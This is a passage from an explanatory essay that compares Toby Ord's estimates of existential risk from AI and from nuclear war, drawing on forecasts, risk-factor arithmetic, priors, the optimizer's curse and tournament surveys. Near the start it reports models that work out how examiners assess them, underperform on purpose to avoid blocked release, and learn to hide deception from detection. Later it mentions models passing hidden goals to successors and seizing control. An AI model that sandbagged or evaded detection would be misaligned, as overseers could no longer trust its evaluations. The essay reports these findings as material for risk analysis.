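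Other changes worried Ord. The race between a few AI laboratories had become a race between the largest companies on Earth, which he expected to push the laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop. But governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He therefore called the overall picture mixed and did not change his estimate.

By November 2025 Ord was less reassured by language models. Companies had added reinforcement learning to their training, which he said had made the models more like agents again. He described models that worked out how examiners would assess them, and models that did badly on purpose when told that a high score would prevent their release. In one OpenAI experiment he described, a model trained against such deception learned to avoid detection and continued to deceive. But he called it an "absolute gift" that researchers could read much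 of the models' reasoning in plain English, which would have astonished him in 2020.

In the book, Ord called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative of any major risk. Five years later he said it was "certainly less speculative", though he still thought progress might stall or alignment might turn out to be fairly easy.

In July 2026, Ord said he had noticed years earlier that much of the danger came from the older assumption that a program would rewrite its own code and become superintelligent before anyone could intervene (80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, transcript). He now expected a slower process in which humans work alongside AI and can correct mistakes, and he thought it looked somewhat safer. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) also lists the dangers he still saw. For example, AI might speed up work on capabilities more than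 work on safety, and a model secretly pursuing its own goals might pass them on to the successor it helped to design.

Ord mentioned a 1 percent chance of extinction in that conversation, but only to show that even a chance that small means about 80 million expected deaths. He does not appear to have revised his 1 in 10 estimate since his 2024 talk.

### If advanced AI is almost certain

The first factor has changed much more clearly than the second. In March 2026 Ord published his own forecast for "transformative AI" in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He loosely defines the term as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038. He gives a 10 percent chance that it arrives within about three years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a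 hundred, so the chance that it arrives within a century is about 90 percent.

In 2020 Ord gave 50 percent. The new milestone is not identical to the earlier one, but it is at least as relevant to his argument because it describes a system capable of taking control.

Other forecasts in the essay moved the same way. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the arrival of human-level AI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. AI researchers' estimates became about 30 percent shorter between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The experts still disagree widely about dates. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, another piece by Wiblin, reports that many of them had moved their forecasts later by the start of 2026, just before new evidence of rapid progress shifted opinion back toward earlier dates. But whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2045 makes little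 difference to a forecast for the whole century.

With Ord's original 20 percent for the second factor, the arithmetic is simple:

90% × 20% = 18%

100% × 20% = 20%

These products, which are not Ord's estimates, would make the AI figure 180 or 200 times the nuclear one. Raising the first factor alone cannot push the ratio above 200, because a probability of 50 percent can at most double. Any larger increase would have to come from the second factor.

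There is also no good reason to hold the second factor fixed. Ord thinks humanity will be least prepared if transformative AI comes soon, which would make a loss of control more likely, but he also now expects AI to develop gradually, which would make it less likely. To keep the total at 10 percent with a first factor of 90 percent, he would have to lower the second from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

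## Whether the two figures can be compared

### Harm that the nuclear figure leaves out

Ord's 1 in 1,000 covers only the catastrophes that a nuclear war would cause by itself. In his May 2024 comment explaining the figure, he said he had not counted nuclear war's role as a risk factor, something that raises total existential risk by making other dangers worse. His example was the effect of coming close to a nuclear war that never happens. For instance, governments that expect to fight each other may be less willing to agree on limits for AI.

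Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues how he would measure a risk factor. Imagine a button that removes one thing from the coming century, then ask how far the total existential risk would fall. He applied this test to war between great powers, which he took to include the two world wars and perhaps the Cold War. He guessed that removing it would cut the total by about a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons:

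1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7%

That is about 17 times the estimate for nuclear war in his table. Ord made the point partly to correct how people who worry about existential risk see others' work. He said they admire someone who works on asteroids but may not recognise someone easing tension between China and America as a colleague, although that tension is a far larger problem.

Replacing the 0.1 percent in the nuclear row with 1.7 percent would be wrong, because great-power war is a wider category than nuclear war and much of its 1.7 points is already counted in other rows. Ord's 10 percent for AI, for example, is an estimate for the world as it is, so it already includes whatever great-power rivalries add to the danger from AI. For this reason, the contributions of different risk factors overlap and don't have to add up to the total.

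A fairer comparison is between how much Ord's total risk would fall without great-power war and how much it would fall without unaligned AI. If the risks are independent, removing AI would lower the total from 1 in 6 to about 7.4 percent. The fall is about nine percentage points rather than ten because some other catastrophe might happen anyway. That is between five and six times the effect of removing great-power war. So even someone who blames nuclear weapons for all the harm from great-power rivalry would still rank AI first on Ord's numbers, but by much less than a hundredfold.

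Ord gave less weight to "double catastrophes", in which two disasters coincide by chance. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. He thought a risk factor adds most to total risk by slightly raising one of the largest risks. Raising a 10 percent risk by a tenth adds a full percentage point, which is ten times his entire estimate for nuclear war.

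The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar case in a comment on the post with Grilo's six-in-a-trillion estimate. He agreed with Grilo that Ord's estimate of direct extinction was too high, but he thought most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons came from something other than current arsenals killing everyone. He argued that a war that wrecked the NATO economies and their chip supply could leave China dominant just as powerful AI arrived, and that one dictator's values might then be locked in for good. He also thought an all-out war would make it much more likely that a state released a secret stock of biological weapons.

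Grilo replied that there had been little research on any of this, and that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to such a lock-in were below 1 in 100 million this century. Shulman did not think the chance was remote. Neither had a model of the process, so both were relying on judgement. Even so, Shulman gave AI priority. He thought extinction made up a far larger share of the total risk from AI than of the total risk from nuclear war, and he had favoured spending less than 1 percent as much on nuclear risk as on AI.

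Shulman had held much the same view for years. In his *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), he agreed that current arsenals were very unlikely to kill everyone, but warned that much larger ones were affordable. If the United States and China spent as large a share of their economies on defence as in the 1950s, and half of that on nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. Warheads could reach the millions in a decade or so. When someone asked him for a number in the discussion of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, he put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1 percent. Another commenter there said that people know one type of existential risk from nuclear war is very small, but have no good idea of the total.

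The charity 80,000 Hours has lowered its estimate of the indirect existential risk from nuclear war. Its older profile, *Nuclear war*, put the direct risk over a century below 0.01 percent and the indirect risk "around 10 times higher", which gives a total close to Ord's. The profile that replaced it, *Nuclear weapons*, puts the total at around 0.01 percent. The charity now guesses that knock-on effects are no more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than the war itself. Survivors might be more exposed to a pandemic, but they might also be more careful, and slower technological progress might give them longer to deal with new dangers. If 0.01 percent is right and Ord's AI figure stands, the risk from AI is 1,000 times the risk from nuclear war, compared with 100 times in Ord's estimates.

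The length of the period matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022), a blog post written after Putin declared a nuclear alert, asks readers to imagine similar crises repeated over a few centuries, with a growing number of nuclear powers. Ord's estimates cover only one century. If the nuclear risk stayed at his 1 in 1,000 per century, it would take more than 10,000 years to add up to the 10 percent he gives for unaligned AI this century. Repeated crises over a few centuries would bring the nuclear risk close to that figure only if the risk per century were much higher than Ord estimates.

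### Two kinds of evidence

Arden Koehler told Ord that the less precedent a danger had, the higher his estimate in the table seemed to be. AI, perhaps the least precedented, had the highest estimate, followed by engineered pandemics. She asked whether this was a coincidence or whether the lack of precedent was raising his estimates.

Ord agreed that there was "a strong connection". Data on long-standing dangers show that such disasters are rare, but there is no similar reassurance for new ones. He also conceded that the big, uncertain numbers "could change the most" in response to a little evidence. His estimate for AI is an average over a broad range of possible values, and new evidence might rule out most of that range.

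Someone who thinks the true risk from AI is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent would estimate it at 10 percent on average, although neither possibility is close to that. Strong evidence for the lower value would reduce the ratio of this estimate to Ord's nuclear figure from 100 to 10, and strong evidence for the higher value would nearly double the ratio.

Koehler suggested that a cautious person should start with a sceptical prior, meaning a low estimate held before seeing the evidence, and move away from it only when the evidence is strong. Ord thought such scepticism might be useful in science, where it guards against false positives and biased researchers. But he did not think it was how a rational person forms beliefs: "You should take a realistic stance on everything." He put the chance that people are no longer in control once smarter-than-human AI exists at between 5 and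 95 percent, and saw no reason to start near zero and make others prove him wrong.

With enough data, people who start from different priors reach roughly the same estimate. Ord pointed out that we can't rely on this for existential risk, because nobody can observe humanity losing its potential and then update their beliefs. The estimate therefore still depends on the choice of prior. Multiplying his range of 5 to 95 percent by his 50 percent chance that such AI arrives gives a risk of 2.5 to 47.5 percent, or 25 to 475 times his nuclear figure.

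Koehler objected that this reasoning could make people worry about everything they don't understand, including dangers nobody has thought of. Ord accepted that there had to be some positive reason for concern, and he gave two for AI. Human control of the planet rests on intelligence, and an AI agent pursuing its own goals would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them. He said he would be a lot less concerned without these arguments. They are good reasons to reject a starting point close to zero, but they give little help in choosing between 5 percent and 20 percent.

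Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can supply a number that governments should rely on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the two computer scientists consider three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it:

- Past cases can supply a rate, as they do for car insurance. But there are no past cases that resemble losing control of a superintelligent machine. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which Narayanan and Kapoor think reveal nothing about the main uncertainties.
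- A reliable theory can supply a rate without past cases of the exact event. Astronomers can work out how often huge asteroids strike from the frequency of small impacts, but AI depends on technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.
- A forecaster can rely on personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers".

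They also show why a good record is weak support for estimates of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one always reports it and the other never gives a number below 1 percent. An examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another, to have a 95 percent chance of telling from their scores which is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks for an entire career without anyone noticing.

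They object only to governments using such forecasts to justify costly restrictions on people who could reasonably disagree, not to researchers or companies making them. They would allow Ord's estimates, which he published to tell readers what he believed. Their argument also doesn't show that the risk from AI is low, because their grounds for rejecting an estimate of 10 percent apply equally to one of 0.1 percent.

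The contrast with nuclear war is also less sharp than it first appears. Ord's nuclear figure multiplies the chance of a full-scale war by the chance that such a war would permanently end humanity's prospects. The first number is fairly well supported by eighty years of crises, false alarms and surveys. The second, which Ord puts at 2 percent, has no historical record behind it and mostly reflects mechanisms nobody has discovered, so it is about as speculative as anything in the AI row.

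### The optimizer's curse

Someone who estimates many risks will set some too high and some too low. Ranking the risks by size tends to move the overestimated ones up the list, so the one ranked first has probably been overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

The size of the effect depends on the size of the errors. The pseudonymous blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that these can easily be enormous. Unlike a guess at the population of Tanzania, a guess at the chance of extinction has almost no sensible upper or lower limits. Many such estimates also multiply several uncertain numbers, which compounds the errors.

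In June 2026 titotal built a simulation to test how much this could matter. It generates 100 threats, each with a true probability of causing extinction. The minimum probability is 1 in 10 million. On average, a tenth of the threats exceed 1 in a million, a hundredth exceed 1 in 100,000, and so on. The program then multiplies each true probability by a random error to produce an estimate, and about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Finally, it picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the true value.

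After thousands of runs, the median estimate for the top threat was about 60,000 times too high. With only 10 threats, it was about 1,000 times too high. Ord's table has about a dozen rows, but titotal prefers to use 100 threats because people also consider and discard many dangers that never reach a published list.

Another version of the simulation had 50 "grounded" threats, with typical errors of a factor of 10, and 50 "speculative" ones, with typical errors of a factor of 100. The true risks of both kinds came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's AI estimate is 100 times his nuclear one, a smaller gap than 175. titotal observed that Ord could therefore reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat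 if he also thought his AI estimate was much less certain, but did not say that he should.

The simulation's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Its true probabilities are so small that there is only about 1 chance in 10,000 that any of the hundred threats carries a risk of 10 percent or more. Anyone who accepts this has almost ruled out Ord's figure for AI before hearing an argument about AI. Ord refused to adopt such a sceptical prior. titotal borrowed the shape of the distribution from events such as earthquakes, war deaths and terrorist attacks, and admitted that each of these patterns describes events of one kind, whereas the simulation compares different kinds of danger.

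Commenters on the post raised the same weakness. If real threats differ by more than the model allows, errors will less often push the wrong one to the top. In response, titotal reran the simulation with a wider spread of true risks and smaller errors. In one example the most dangerous threat was about ten million times as dangerous as the least, yet the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. titotal added that people's guesses probably vary more than the real dangers do, since answers to some survey questions differ by a factor of a hundred billion.

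A 100-fold cut would bring Ord's AI figure down to 0.1 percent, level with his nuclear figure. But the right correction depends on how much scepticism an estimate already includes. Ord says his numbers average over the ways he might be wrong, and if he has done that well, he has already made the adjustment. titotal looked for existential risk researchers who lower extreme estimates because the evidence is thin, and found none. The simulation gives good reason to expect the highest figure in such a table to be too high, but any estimate it gives of the size of the error depends mostly on its assumptions.

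### Other people's estimates of both risks

Independent forecasts offer another check. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with superforecasters and specialists in each danger. Over several months, participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. No one can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say, and paid them for persuasive explanations.

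The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent from nuclear war and 0.38 percent from AI. The medians among specialists were 0.55 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for AI. In both groups the AI figure is only about five times the nuclear one.

Aird (2020) collected earlier estimates in a public database. Two of its sources cover both dangers: a survey taken at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong.

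| Source | What it estimates | Nuclear war | AI | AI divided by nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse within 100 years | 0.005% | 0–10% | 0–2,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | 5.1 |
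| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% | 5.5 |

Most of these estimates cover extinction alone, so the comparable ratio for Ord depends on how many of his AI catastrophes kill everyone. If half of them do, his figures for extinction are about 0.05 percent from nuclear war and 5 percent from AI. The tournament's superforecasters nearly match his nuclear figure, but their figure for AI is about a thirteenth of his. The specialists are fairly close to him on AI, but their figure for nuclear war is 11 times his. If only a tenth of his AI catastrophes kill everyone, his ratio is much closer to the tournament's, so some of the gap between 100 and 5 may come from the difference in definitions.

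The specialists' ratio also combines estimates from two groups, with AI experts estimating the risk from AI and only 12 nuclear experts estimating the risk from nuclear war. People who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than others do, which could raise either estimate. The superforecasters' ratio is easier to interpret because the same group answered both questions.

The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent for extinction from AI and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too small to see on the organisers' graph. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed" by months of argument, even among the most active participants, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went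 beyond AI. The forecasts were also made before most of the recent shift towards expecting advanced AI sooner, so the same people might give higher AI figures now.

The wording of the question may matter more than any of this. As titotal recounts, the institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median answers were 5 percent for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

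Both answers dropped by a factor of more than half a million, so it is hard to trust either version as a measure of the risk. But AI's share of the total changed little, from two-fifths to a half. The respondents had a fairly stable sense of how much of the danger came from AI, even though they had only a vague sense of how large it was.
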